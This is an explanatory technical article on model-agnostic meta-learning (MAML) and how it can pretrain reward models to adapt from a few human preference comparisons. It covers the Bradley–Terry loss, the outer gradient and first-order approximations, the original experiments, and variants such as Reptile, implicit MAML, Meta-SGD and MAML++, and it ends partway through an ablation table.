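# Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) and its use for pretraining reward models

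## Reward models, and learning from few examples

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) trains a neural network so that it can later learn a new task from very little data. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced it in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* and tested it on curve fitting, image recognition and the control of simulated robots. Other researchers have since applied it to reward models, networks that score behaviour by how well it matches what someone wants. Training a reward model usually takes hundreds or thousands of human judgements. Researchers hope that with MAML a handful will be enough for each new person or task, because the network starts from weights trained on data from earlier people and tasks.

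### Policies, rewards and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and the reward function is the rule that calculates the rewards. In current systems, the policy is a neural network that takes in a situation and outputs a probability for each possible action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates both rules with a thermostat. The policy decides whether the heater is on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy switches the heater at random at first, but after much trial and error it learns to heat the room when it is cold.

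Most goals are harder to write down than a target temperature. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward has to be a function of its sensor readings, such as camera pixels and joint angles, and it is unclear what function would measure how well the egg is scrambled. An engineer can write a rough substitute, but a policy trained on it will often score highly without doing what anyone wanted. Chatbots pose the same problem, since there is no formula for how helpful an answer is.

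Researchers can learn a reward from people by collecting human judgements of behaviour and training a network, called a reward model, to predict them. The network's output is then used as the reward. People can also demonstrate the desired behaviour and let an algorithm infer the reward, but this fails when they can recognise what they want but cannot perform it. Christiano and colleagues trained a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips with less than an hour of human judgements of its attempts, though nobody could have demonstrated the movement by steering its joints by hand. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out a research programme at DeepMind with the founding assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. In this approach, the policy learns how to achieve the goal that the reward model represents.

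Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person will watch in order to reward the policy directly. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of the robot's or game player's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest.

For language models, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate hired labellers' answers to about 13,000 prompts. Then they had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning. The policy generated answers to another 31,000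 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the policy's weights to raise the scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation model.

### From comparisons to a loss function

Both teams trained on people's judgements of which of several options was better, rather than on absolute scores. Christiano and colleagues found that people are much more consistent when they compare than when they score. But training the policy requires a score for each behaviour, so there has to be a way to get scores for A and B from the judgement "A is better than B".

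The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a positive strength *p*, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the combined strength:

P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A neural network's output can be any number, negative ones included, so one writes each strength as p = e^r and lets the network produce r, the reward. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) leaves

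P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the model gives A a reward one higher than B. Then the probability that the judge picks A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings work on the same principle: the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often the stronger one wins.

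Training picks the weights under which the judgements that people actually made are most probable. Multiplying many probabilities together is awkward, so one takes logarithms, which turns the product into a sum, and flips the sign to get something to minimise. For each comparison the loss is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

and the training algorithm averages it over the dataset. A model that puts the preferred option ahead by 1 incurs a loss of 0.31. If it has the pair the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient is nearly three times as strong (0.73 against 0.27). The comparisons that the model gets wrong therefore move it most. That is what one wants when the labels are right. When one label in a set of five is a slip of the finger, it is a nuisance.

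The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves the probability at 0.73. Comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies, and a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting their reward model's output so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. Doubling both rewards, however, turns a difference of 1 into 2 and raises the probability to 0.88, so the spread of the rewards encodes how reliably the judge chooses the better option.

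In robotics, judges compare short clips, and r(A) is the sum of the rewards at each moment of clip A. To allow for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95 however large the difference in reward. Some allowance of this kind seems wise, because InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. A single comparison carries at most one bit of information, and usually less.

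### Scarce feedback

In 2018, Leike and colleagues listed five obstacles to scaling up reward modelling, the first of which was the amount of feedback. They noted that even a lookup table could represent the correct reward given unlimited data of the right kind. But whether a model could become accurate enough on an affordable budget depended on how well it generalised from the data it had. One remedy they proposed was to use the large amount of existing prose and video, either by pretraining on it or by paying annotators to label it. They estimated that annotating every film longer than 40 minutes in the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million.

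This obstacle has largely gone for general-purpose reward models. Reward models for text now start from pretrained language models, and other language models supply much of the feedback. Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgement in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a dataset of tens of millions of preference pairs. In the large-scale stage of its construction, language models and an earlier reward model labelled and filtered the pairs without human annotation.

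Those cheap labels reflect general taste, though. A language model can predict which of two answers most readers would find clearer, but somebody has to tell it that a particular user hates bullet points, or that a household wants its robot to keep mugs away from the laptop. Each new person or robot task starts with no comparisons. At Lambert's prices, labelling 33,000 prompts, as for InstructGPT, would cost between $33,000 and $330,000, which a company can pay once but hardly once per user.

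It isn't obvious how much individual taste there is for a reward model to learn. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on labellers whose judgements were in the training data and 69.6% on the others. This small drop suggests that a shared reward model can work fairly well for new labellers without adapting to each one. But these labellers had all passed the same screening test and followed the same written instructions, so they probably differed less than the public does.

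### Why five examples are not enough

In K-shot learning, a model receives K examples of a new task and must then do well on further examples of it. In classification, K is the number of examples per class, so one-shot learning with five classes means five examples in all. The K examples the model learns from are the support set, and the further examples, used only to judge the result, are the query set. For a reward model, the support set might be ten comparisons by one person and the query set twenty other comparisons by the same person. The two sets must be kept apart because a large network can fit almost any ten comparisons perfectly, so only its performance on the query set shows whether it has learned the person's taste or memorised ten answers.

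The obvious approach, pretraining one network on all the old tasks pooled together and then fine-tuning it on the new support set, can fail. Finn and colleagues show how with a toy problem in which each task is a sine wave with its own height, between 0.1 and 5, and its own sideways shift. Those two numbers define the wave, so five points are plenty for a model that has already learned that the tasks are sine waves. But their network has about 1,760 weights, and countless settings of those weights fit any five points. Most of those settings give the wrong values between the points.

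Pooled pretraining does little to narrow the choice. The same input has different correct outputs in different tasks, so a single network does best by giving their average, which here is one fixed wave of height about 1.6 (if heights and shifts are spread evenly over their ranges). That training doesn't favour weights that a small change would adapt to another sine wave. Finn and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained network on five points and reported "catastrophic overfitting".

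Preferences can cancel out in the same way. Suppose half of users prefer short answers and half prefer long ones. The Bradley–Terry loss on their pooled comparisons is lowest when length doesn't affect the reward, so a model trained on this data has only a new user's five comparisons from which to learn that length matters.

Results on photographs support this. On MiniImagenet, a standard test with five classes to tell apart, random guessing gets 20% accuracy. Fine-tuning a pretrained network reached 28.9% with one image per class and 49.8% with five. A nearest-neighbour rule, which leaves the weights unchanged and gives each new image the label of the most similar known one, reached 41.1% and 51.0%. With one image per class, fine-tuning was therefore worse than not training on the new task at all. These networks were small by today's standards, and large pretrained models may well do better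 when fine-tuned on little data.

Reward models can overfit even with far more than five examples. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, and each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, their reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process each prompt's comparisons together as one unit. Lambert reports that one pass over the data is still the most common practice. With only five comparisons, a model will memorise them if trained for several passes, but one cautious pass will barely move it from the average preferences it started with.

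### Where MAML belongs

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, addresses this by using whole tasks as training examples. The model learns from each task's small support set, and is trained to improve its score on the matching query set. The oldest approach, which goes back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1987 and by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in the early 1990s, replaces gradient descent with a learned update rule. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues revived it for deep networks in 2016. A second approach, used in Siamese networks (2015), matching networks (2016) and prototypical networks (2017), learns a feature space in which similar things lie close together and classifies a new example by comparing it with known ones. This works well for images, but Finn and colleagues point out that it is hard to extend to problems such as reinforcement learning. A third approach, which includes the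 memory-augmented networks of 2016, takes the support set as input and holds what it has learned in the network's activations, leaving the weights unchanged. A language model does much the same with examples in its prompt, which is known as in-context adaptation. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) notes that models of this third kind usually cope less well than optimisation-based methods with tasks unlike those in training. *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning* (2023) cites a study in which they fell behind MAML as the tasks grew more varied, though it tested purpose-built networks, not language models. MAML, from 2017, is among the earliest and most popular optimisation-based methods. It keeps ordinary gradient descent as the update rule and learns only the initialisation, meaning the starting weights.

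## How MAML trains a starting point

MAML's loss measures how well a network would perform after a few steps of gradient descent on a new task, whereas the loss in ordinary pretraining measures how well it performs with its current weights. The initialisation that MAML produces may therefore perform badly on every task before adaptation, as long as the network performs well after those few steps. The phase that produces this initialisation is called meta-training.

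### One round of meta-training

Meta-training needs a collection of tasks, each with enough examples to fill a support set and a query set. It starts from random weights θ and repeats four steps:

1. Sample a few tasks. In the sine-wave problem a task is one wave. For a reward model it could be one person.
2. For each task *i*, take a gradient step from θ that lowers the loss on its support set, Sᵢ. This gives adapted weights θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Sᵢ(θ), where α is the inner step size. Every task gets its own adapted copy, and all the copies start from the same θ.
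3. Measure each copy's loss on its task's query set, Qᵢ(θᵢ′).
4. Add up the query losses and move θ so as to lower the sum: θ ← θ − β∇Σ Qᵢ(θᵢ′), where β is the outer step size and the gradient is taken with respect to θ. Then discard the copies.

The adaptation in step 2 is called the inner loop, and the update in step 4 is called the outer loop. After meta-training, adapting the network to a new task requires only the inner loop. The user supplies a support set and trains the network on it for a few gradient steps.

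If gradient descent from a starting point only memorises the support set, the query loss is high, so the outer loop moves away from that starting point. Setting α to zero removes the inner loop and leaves joint training, which is the pooled pretraining that failed on the sine waves.

MAML does not depend on the network's architecture and works with any loss that has a usable gradient, which is why Finn and colleagues called it model-agnostic. It adds no weights to the network. Because adaptation is plain gradient descent, it can use more steps or more data than in meta-training. For MiniImagenet, Finn and colleagues used five inner steps during meta-training and ten on the test tasks.

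### The outer gradient and its cost

The gradient in step 4 is the difficult part because the query loss depends on θ′, which is computed from θ by a gradient step.

Suppose first that the network has a single weight. The adapted weight is θ′ = θ − αS′(θ). If θ increases by a small amount ε, the slope S′(θ) changes by S″(θ)ε, so the adapted weight increases by (1 − αS″(θ))ε. By the chain rule, the slope of the query loss with respect to θ is therefore (1 − αS″(θ)) × Q′(θ′).

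With many weights the second derivative becomes a matrix, H, called the Hessian. Each entry gives the rate at which the gradient for one weight changes as another weight moves. The outer gradient for one task is

∇Q(θ′) with respect to θ = (I − αH) × [gradient of Q, evaluated at θ′]

where I is the identity matrix and H holds the second derivatives of the support loss at θ. If the inner loop takes several steps, each step contributes its own factor (I − αH), as Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, show by applying the chain rule repeatedly.

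In directions where the support loss curves steeply, αH is close to 1 and the factor is close to 0. The inner step ends up in nearly the same place wherever it began, so moving the initialisation would achieve little. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, the factor is close to 1. The inner step corrects almost nothing there, so the initialisation itself has to be about right.

The outer gradient needs only the product of H with a single vector, which standard software can compute with one extra backward pass, without building the matrix. Writing out H would be impractical for a large network. Even the small sine-wave network has a Hessian of 3.1 million entries, and a network with a billion weights would have one of 10¹⁸. In *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2019) report that the computation per iteration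 is proportional to the square of the number of weights in general, but only to the number of weights for neural networks trained by backpropagation.

Long inner loops still take a lot of time and memory. To differentiate through five steps, the computer has to store all five. According to *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026), time and memory both grow in proportion to the number of steps multiplied by the number of weights, which is a constraint for language models. *PERK* (2025) applies MAML-style training to a language model's adapter (a small set of added weights). Its inner loop runs every step, but the software stores only the last few, which makes the gradient slightly less accurate. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) reorganises how the computer calculates the derivatives, and reports memory savings of up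 to 95% in a representative case and a 25% reduction in running time.

### Leaving out the second derivatives

The first-order approximation replaces (I − αH) with I, so the outer gradient for a task is the ordinary gradient of the query loss at the adapted weights. Nichol and colleagues point out that this takes little code. The code adapts a copy of the model, computes the copy's gradient on the query set, and applies that gradient to the initialisation. It does not differentiate through the inner loop, so it does not need to keep the loop's steps in memory.

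It looks a little odd to compute a gradient in one place and apply it in another. It is also natural to suspect that the result is joint training under another name. Nichol and colleagues explain why it isn't. For a small inner step, the gradient at the adapted weights is approximately

g_Q − αH_Q g_S

where g_S and g_Q are the gradients of the support and query losses at the initialisation, and H_Q holds the second derivatives of the query loss. On its own, g_Q would give joint training. The other term, averaged over random choices of examples from the same task, pushes the initialisation towards places where g_S and g_Q point in similar directions. At such a place, a step that lowers the loss on the support set also lowers it on the query set, so what the model learns from a few examples carries over to the rest of the task.

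The first-order version still includes some curvature information because it evaluates the gradient after the inner step. In the same small-step analysis, full MAML contains twice as much of the generalisation term as the first-order version.

The first-order approximation leaves an error that more training cannot remove. Fallah and colleagues prove that full MAML can bring the outer gradient arbitrarily close to zero, but they guarantee only that the first-order version can bring it down to a level proportional to the inner step size and to how much the tasks' gradients differ. This error is small when the steps are small or the tasks are similar.

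Omitting second derivatives matters more when the inner loop adapts only part of the network. *Optimization Encoders* (2026) analyses neural fields, networks that represent an image or shape as a function of position. The inner loop adjusts a short code for each item while the weights of the shared decoder stay fixed. Those weights still affect every inner step because they determine the code's gradient. Without second derivatives, the outer loop trains the decoder to use a finished code but no longer trains it to make the inner steps produce a good one. A reward model that adapted only a short vector for each person and shared all its other weights would have the same weakness.

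### A worked example with two tasks

An example with one weight, θ, and two tasks shows how the three methods differ. Let the loss on task A be ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and the loss on task B be (3/2)(θ − 4)², which is lowest at θ = 4. Their second derivatives are 1 and 3. Adaptation is one gradient step of size 0.25, and for simplicity each task uses the same function for its support and query losses.

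The inner step on task A takes θ to θ − 0.25θ = 0.75θ, which removes a quarter of the distance to the best weight. On task B the gradient is 3(θ − 4), so the same step size removes three quarters of the distance.

Joint training finds the θ where the gradients at θ itself sum to zero. Solving θ + 3(θ − 4) = 0 gives θ = 3.

First-order MAML uses the gradients at the adapted weights. These gradients are 0.75θ for task A and 3 × 0.25(θ − 4) = 0.75(θ − 4) for task B, and they sum to zero at θ = 2.

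Full MAML multiplies each of these gradients by its factor (1 − αH), which is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The condition becomes 0.5625θ + 0.1875(θ − 4) = 0, so θ = 1.

| Method | Starting point | Total loss before adaptation | Task A after one step | Task B after one step | Total after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 3 | 6 | 2.531 | 0.094 | 2.625 |
| First-order MAML | 2 | 8 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
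| Full MAML | 1 | 14 | 0.281 | 0.844 | 1.125 |

Before adaptation, full MAML has by far the highest loss, more than twice that of joint training. After one inner step, it has the lowest. Full MAML starts close to task A because the inner step can reduce the loss only a little there, and it relies on the inner step for task B, where the step can reduce the loss a lot.

The first-order version stops at θ = 2 because it ignores this difference. The adapted weights there are 1.5 for A and 3.5 for B, and their gradients, 1.5 and −1.5, cancel. But lowering the starting point by 0.1 lowers the adapted weight for A by 0.075 and the one for B by only 0.025. This reduces A's loss about three times as much as it increases B's, so full MAML keeps lowering θ towards 1.

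For losses of this shape, the starting point is a weighted average of the tasks' best parameters. If h is a task's curvature (its second derivative), joint training weights the task by h, first-order MAML by h(1 − αh), and full MAML by h(1 − αh)². Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, derive the rules for joint training and full MAML in linear regression, and call a task hard if gradient descent converges slowly on it. If all tasks have the same curvature, they are weighted equally, so MAML and joint training pick the same starting point. Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2019) also found this in *Online Meta-Learning*. In this simple setting, then, MAML can improve on joint training only if the tasks differ in how fast gradient descent solves them, as well as in their answers.

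MAML favors slow tasks only up to a point. If task A's curvature were 0.1, one step would make almost no progress on it, but a bad start would also add almost nothing to its loss. Full MAML would therefore start at about 2.65, closer to B.

Small support sets weaken the effect much more. The example assumed that the inner step follows the exact gradient, but with only a few examples the gradient is noisy. Collins and colleagues give a formula for the extra weight this adds to each task, which is largest for steep ones. Suppose the two losses come from fitting a line through the origin to noiseless points, with normally distributed inputs and five points per support set. By their formula, the best starting point moves from 1 to about 2.4, and the average loss after adaptation is 2.80, against 3.08 for joint training. MAML's advantage shrinks from 57% to 9%.

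Many different settings of a neural network's weights compute the same function, and MAML can find one that adapts quickly. Nichol and colleagues used a version of the sine-wave problem in which the sideways shifts cover a full cycle, so the average wave is zero everywhere. Any network that always outputs zero is then optimal for joint training. The network that MAML produces also outputs roughly zero before adaptation, but its internal features allow a few gradient steps to turn the flat line into the right wave.

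### The 2017 experiments

Finn and colleagues tested the method on problems where pooling the tasks should do badly, and on standard tests of image recognition.

For the sine waves, they meta-trained a network with two hidden layers of 40 units, using ten points per wave and one inner step. The comparison network had the same architecture but was pretrained on all the waves together, and they tuned its step size for the new task. Given five points from a new wave, the MAML network had a mean squared error of 0.67 after one gradient step and 0.35 after ten. The pretrained network's error was 2.41 after one step and 2.19 after ten. Always predicting the average wave would give an error of about 3.0 if heights and shifts are spread evenly, so fine-tuning the pretrained network achieved rather little.

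When all the points came from one half of the input range, the MAML network still predicted the other half of the wave correctly. It could only have learned that shape from earlier tasks. It also kept improving for ten gradient steps, although meta-training had optimised it for one, which suggests that the initialisation was not tuned to improve for only one step.

They also tested whether averaging the weights of trained networks would give a good starting point. They trained 500 networks, each on a different wave, averaged their weights, and fine-tuned the result on five points. After ten steps, its error was between 2.7 and 5.6, depending on the regularisation, which is higher than with pooled pretraining.

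Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. Finn and colleagues used 1,200 characters for meta-training and the rest for testing. With five characters to tell apart and one example of each, MAML reached 98.7% accuracy, and the best earlier method in their comparison reached 98.4%. This small lead means little, because the earlier studies may have divided the characters differently. With twenty characters and one example of each, MAML reached 95.8% and the earlier method 95.0%.

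MiniImagenet left more room for improvement:

| Method | One image per class | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a pretrained network | 28.86% | 49.79% |
| Matching networks | 43.56% | 55.31% |
| Learned update rule | 43.44% | 60.60% |
| First-order MAML | 48.07% | 63.15% |
| Full MAML | 48.70% | 63.11% |

MAML beat fine-tuning by 20 percentage points with one image per class and by 13 with five. Its margins over the specialised few-shot methods were smaller but still clear in most cases. Later comparisons used stronger pretrained networks and were less favourable to MAML.

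Full and first-order MAML were indistinguishable, given 95% confidence intervals of nearly two points either side with one image and about one point with five. The first-order version also sped up network computation by roughly a third. Finn and colleagues were surprised by the similar results. They suggested as a partial explanation that networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, are almost linear over short distances, so second derivatives are often close to zero. This can't fully explain the result, because squared error is curved even when the model is linear. The model in the worked example above is linear, and its losses have curvatures of 1 and 3. The inner step size α for MiniImagenet was also only 0.01, and a small α shrinks the term αH that the first-order version omits.

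Meta-training can use many tasks built from few classes. On MiniImagenet with one image per class, it runs for 60,000 rounds of four tasks each, for a total of 240,000 tasks from 64 training classes. This is possible because each task uses five classes, and there are about 7.6 million ways to choose five classes out of 64.

The remaining experiments trained policies for two simulated robots, a two-dimensional "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", to run at a target speed or in a target direction. For speed, the reward was the negative of the difference between the robot's speed and the target, which the researchers drew at random for each task, from 0 to 2 for the cheetah and from 0 to 3 for the ant. For direction, the reward was the robot's speed in the target direction, either forwards or backwards. The policy did not receive the target as an input, so only the rewards carried information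 about it.

On the cheetah's direction task, the total reward per attempt averaged −51 before adaptation, 293 after one gradient step and 316 after three. MAML adapted substantially faster than pretraining in all four combinations of robot and goal, and in some of them a pretrained policy did worse than one with random weights. The direction tasks are an easy test in one respect, because there are only two directions and the policy was trained on both during meta-training. Adaptation therefore had to identify the task rather than learn anything new. The speed tasks are more demanding, since a target speed may fall between those used in meta-training.

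Finn and colleagues also tried adapting only a small vector fed into the network while keeping the network's weights fixed. This worked about as well as MAML for moving a point to a goal on a plane, but on the cheetah's direction task the average reward was −43 after three adaptation steps.

### Policies need fresh data, reward models do not

Adaptation in the running experiments was quick, but meta-training was slow. Each inner step for the cheetah used 20 attempts of 200 time steps. With 40 tasks in each round and up to 500 rounds, the inner loop alone could take 400,000 attempts. Image recognition avoids this repeated data collection by reusing the same photographs.

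Policies use up so much experience because they generate their own training data. Software can't differentiate the environment's reaction to an action, so a policy-gradient method estimates the gradient from the policy's own attempts and makes actions that led to high reward more probable. The estimate is valid only for the policy that made the attempts, and each inner step changes the policy. MAML therefore collects one batch of attempts with the initial policy, to adapt it, and another with the adapted policy, to calculate the outer gradient, as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. Every additional inner step needs another batch.

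A subtler problem is that the initial policy determines what the inner loop can learn from. In the tutorial's example, a robot cook has to find the cutlery in a new kitchen. If the initial policy never opens a drawer, its attempts contain no information about where the cutlery is, and a gradient step on them can't help. A correct outer gradient would give the initial policy credit for opening drawers, even when that earns no immediate reward. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, note that the original derivation of MAML leaves out the terms that assign this credit, which biases the gradient. Putting them back makes the gradient estimates noisier, and the noise grows with the number of attempts in the inner loop. Many researchers still omit them.

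Reward models avoid these problems. A person's ten comparisons stay the same whatever the model's weights are, so the inner loop can use them for any number of steps, and the outer loop can use the query comparisons in every round. The Bradley–Terry loss is also differentiable from end to end. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) applied MAML to robots' reward models in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*. They observe that this loss is the standard one for two-way classification, where the model predicts which of two clips the person chose. They argue that adapting a policy directly would probably need more human judgements because reinforcement learning is a much harder problem, but they did not test this. Reinforcement learning is still necessary, but it happens after the reward model has adapted.

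A reward model with two weights shows what MAML can learn from comparisons. Suppose an answer's reward is u × v × length, and users again split evenly between long and short answers. Joint training then has its lowest loss at v = 0, whatever the value of u. A new user picks the longer of two answers that differ by one unit of length. At v = 0, the slope of the loss is −u/2 for v and zero for u, so a gradient step of size 0.1 raises v to 0.05u and leaves u unchanged. The longer answer's reward now exceeds the shorter one's by u × 0.05u = 0.05u².

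If u is 1, the difference is 0.05, and the model gives a probability of 51% that this user will choose the longer answer next time, so the comparison has barely changed its prediction. If u is 10, the difference is 5 and the probability is over 99%, which is far too confident after one judgement. Suppose users follow their own taste 80% of the time. Two judgements by the same person then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the model predicts this probability when u is about 3.9. With v starting at zero, this value of u minimises the query loss, so MAML would converge to it, whereas joint training leaves the value of u to chance.

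## Cheaper, steadier and probabilistic versions of MAML

MAML differentiates through every inner step, uses one hand-picked step size, adapts all the weights, and returns a single adapted model. Researchers have changed each of these features to save memory, stop meta-training from failing, limit overfitting, or represent uncertainty. They usually tested these variants on Omniglot and MiniImagenet, so the results are fairly easy to compare.

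### Cheaper outer gradients

Nichol and colleagues introduced Reptile alongside their analysis of the first-order approximation. Reptile trains a copy of the network on one task for *k* gradient steps, then moves the initialisation part of the way towards the result:

θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ)

Here θ̃ is the adapted weights and ε is the fraction of the distance to move toward them. Reptile has no query loss, so a task's examples don't have to be split. If a person has given only ten comparisons, all ten can go into training. First-order MAML does need the split. Its accuracy fell when the last batch of examples overlapped with the earlier ones, while Reptile's did not.

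With one inner step, Reptile is just joint training, because the move from θ to θ̃ is an ordinary gradient step. From the second step on, Reptile evaluates each gradient at weights that earlier batches have already changed, which adds the term that rewards generalisation within a task. Relative to the joint-training term, this term has half the weight it has in first-order MAML and a quarter of the weight it has in full MAML. Its weight grows with the number of steps, and Reptile did improve with longer inner loops.

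Nichol and colleagues also argue informally that Reptile moves toward a point close to every task's solutions. In the previous section's two-task example, where the best weights are 0 and 4, the starting point Reptile learns is 3 with one inner step, 2.73 with two and 2.27 with five, approaching the midpoint, 2, as the inner loop gets longer. Full MAML's starting point was 1 because its objective accounts for one task being slower to learn.

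On MiniImagenet with one image per class, Reptile reached 50.0%, against 48.7% for MAML. Both figures come from classifying all the query images together, which lets the network's normalisation layers share information across images. Reptile reached 47.1% when it classified each image separately. On Omniglot with twenty characters and one example of each, Reptile and first-order MAML both reached 89.4%, well below the 95.8% published for full MAML. In reinforcement learning, Nichol and colleagues reported only negative results, because joint training was hard to beat.

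Implicit MAML keeps the second derivatives but does not store the inner loop. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, define the adapted weights φ as the minimum of

S(φ) + (λ/2)‖φ − θ‖²

where S is the support loss and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the initialisation. Without the penalty, a long inner loop would lose its dependence on θ, and the outer loop would have nothing to improve.

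At the minimum the two parts balance, so for a single weight S′(φ) + λ(φ − θ) = 0. Suppose θ moves by ε and φ moves by δ in response. The balance still has to hold, which requires S″δ + λ(δ − ε) = 0, and therefore δ = ε / (1 + S″/λ). With many weights, the outer gradient is

(I + H/λ)⁻¹ × [gradient of Q, evaluated at φ]

where H holds the second derivatives of the support loss at the adapted weights. The route from θ to φ doesn't appear in the formula, so the computer can forget it, and the inner loop can use any optimiser. Nobody has to invert the matrix either. Rajeswaran and colleagues approximate the result with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, each of which needs one product of H with a vector.

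In an Omniglot test with twenty characters and five examples of each, ordinary MAML filled a 12-gigabyte graphics card at about 16 inner steps, whereas implicit MAML's memory use did not grow with the number of steps. With one example per character, implicit MAML's accuracy was 94.5% using gradient descent in the inner loop and 96.2% using a second-order optimiser. However, its inner loop must get close to the minimum, because any remaining distance causes an error in the outer gradient.

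The penalty is also useful in reward models. If a model can fit five comparisons perfectly, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the reward differences grow, so it has no minimum. Adding the penalty gives the loss a minimum at finite reward differences.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Fallah and colleagues prove that full MAML brings the outer gradient below ε within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², even when the losses are not convex. A small gradient means that meta-training has levelled off, possibly at an initialisation far from the best one. The theorem requires an inner step size of at most 1/(6L), where L is the largest curvature of any task's loss. In the two-task example L is 3, so the limit would be 0.056, less than a quarter of the step size used there.

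The guarantee also depends on how much data each round uses. With B tasks per round, K support examples and M query examples per task, the gradient is only certain to fall to a level of order

√(σ²/B + s²/(BM) + s²/K)

where σ measures how much the tasks' gradients differ and s how much the gradients of single examples differ within a task. Sampling more tasks shrinks the first two terms but not the third. If every person gives five comparisons, recruiting more people doesn't help with that part.

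This is less serious than it sounds, because the theorem measures progress on an idealised objective in which the inner step follows the exact gradient for the task. With only five comparisons from a person, the inner step will be noisy anyway, so the initialisation needs to work well after a noisy step. If an implementation computes both the inner step and its derivative from the same five comparisons, its outer gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of this more realistic objective.

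The first-order approximation adds the lasting error described in the previous section. Fallah and colleagues show this on a small matrix problem with 20 tasks and exact gradients, where the first-order version levelled off early while full MAML kept improving. With noisy gradients and 50 similar tasks, the two did equally well, but the first-order version was worse again when the tasks were less similar. For reward models, the approximation is therefore riskier when people's tastes differ widely, which is also when adaptation matters most.

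Fallah and colleagues propose a way to get the guarantee of full MAML without second derivatives. It estimates the product of H with a vector v from two ordinary gradients:

Hv ≈ [∇S(θ + δv) − ∇S(θ − δv)] / 2δ

This approximation requires two extra gradient evaluations per task. If δ is too large, the approximation is poor, and if δ is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and rounding errors dominate their difference. Rounding is a bigger problem for language models because they usually train in 16-bit arithmetic.

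### Step sizes and stability

Finn and colleagues used the same step size for every weight. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-SGD*, found that this choice matters a good deal. On a sine-wave problem, MAML's errors rose when they retrained it with a step size of 0.1 instead of 0.01. Their own method learns the step sizes along with the initialisation:

θ′ = θ − a ∘ ∇S(θ)

The vector a has one entry for each weight, and ∘ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. An entry near zero freezes its weight during adaptation, and a negative entry moves the weight in the opposite direction from usual. With one inner step, Meta-SGD reached 50.5% on MiniImagenet with one image per class, compared with 48.7% for MAML with five steps, though the confidence intervals overlap.

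Learned step sizes can also correct a reward model whose predictions change too much or too little after one comparison. In the previous section's model, where an answer's reward was u × v × length, u had to grow to about 3.9 before one comparison changed the prediction by the right amount. With u fixed at 1, a step size of 1.5 for v has the same effect.

Meta-SGD doubles the number of values the outer loop has to learn. In *How to train your MAML*, Antoniou, Edwards and Storkey (2018) instead learn one step size for each layer at each inner step. This is part of MAML++, a set of fixes they designed after finding that MAML often failed to train properly. In the example they plot, two of three runs became erratic. They attribute this to the long path of the outer gradient, which passes through every layer once for each inner step and so can explode or vanish, and to the lack of skip connections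 in their network to carry it past the layers.

To stabilize training, MAML++ measures the query loss after every inner step, not only the last, so each step receives its own gradient. It weights these losses equally at first, then gradually shifts the weight to the last one. It also uses the first-order approximation for the first 50 of 150 epochs and second derivatives afterwards. Runs that began this way showed no exploding or vanishing gradients.

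Antoniou and colleagues tested the repairs one at a time on Omniglot, with twenty characters and one example of each:

| Change to MAML | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (their own run of MAML) | 91.27% |
| Query loss after every inner step | 91.53% |
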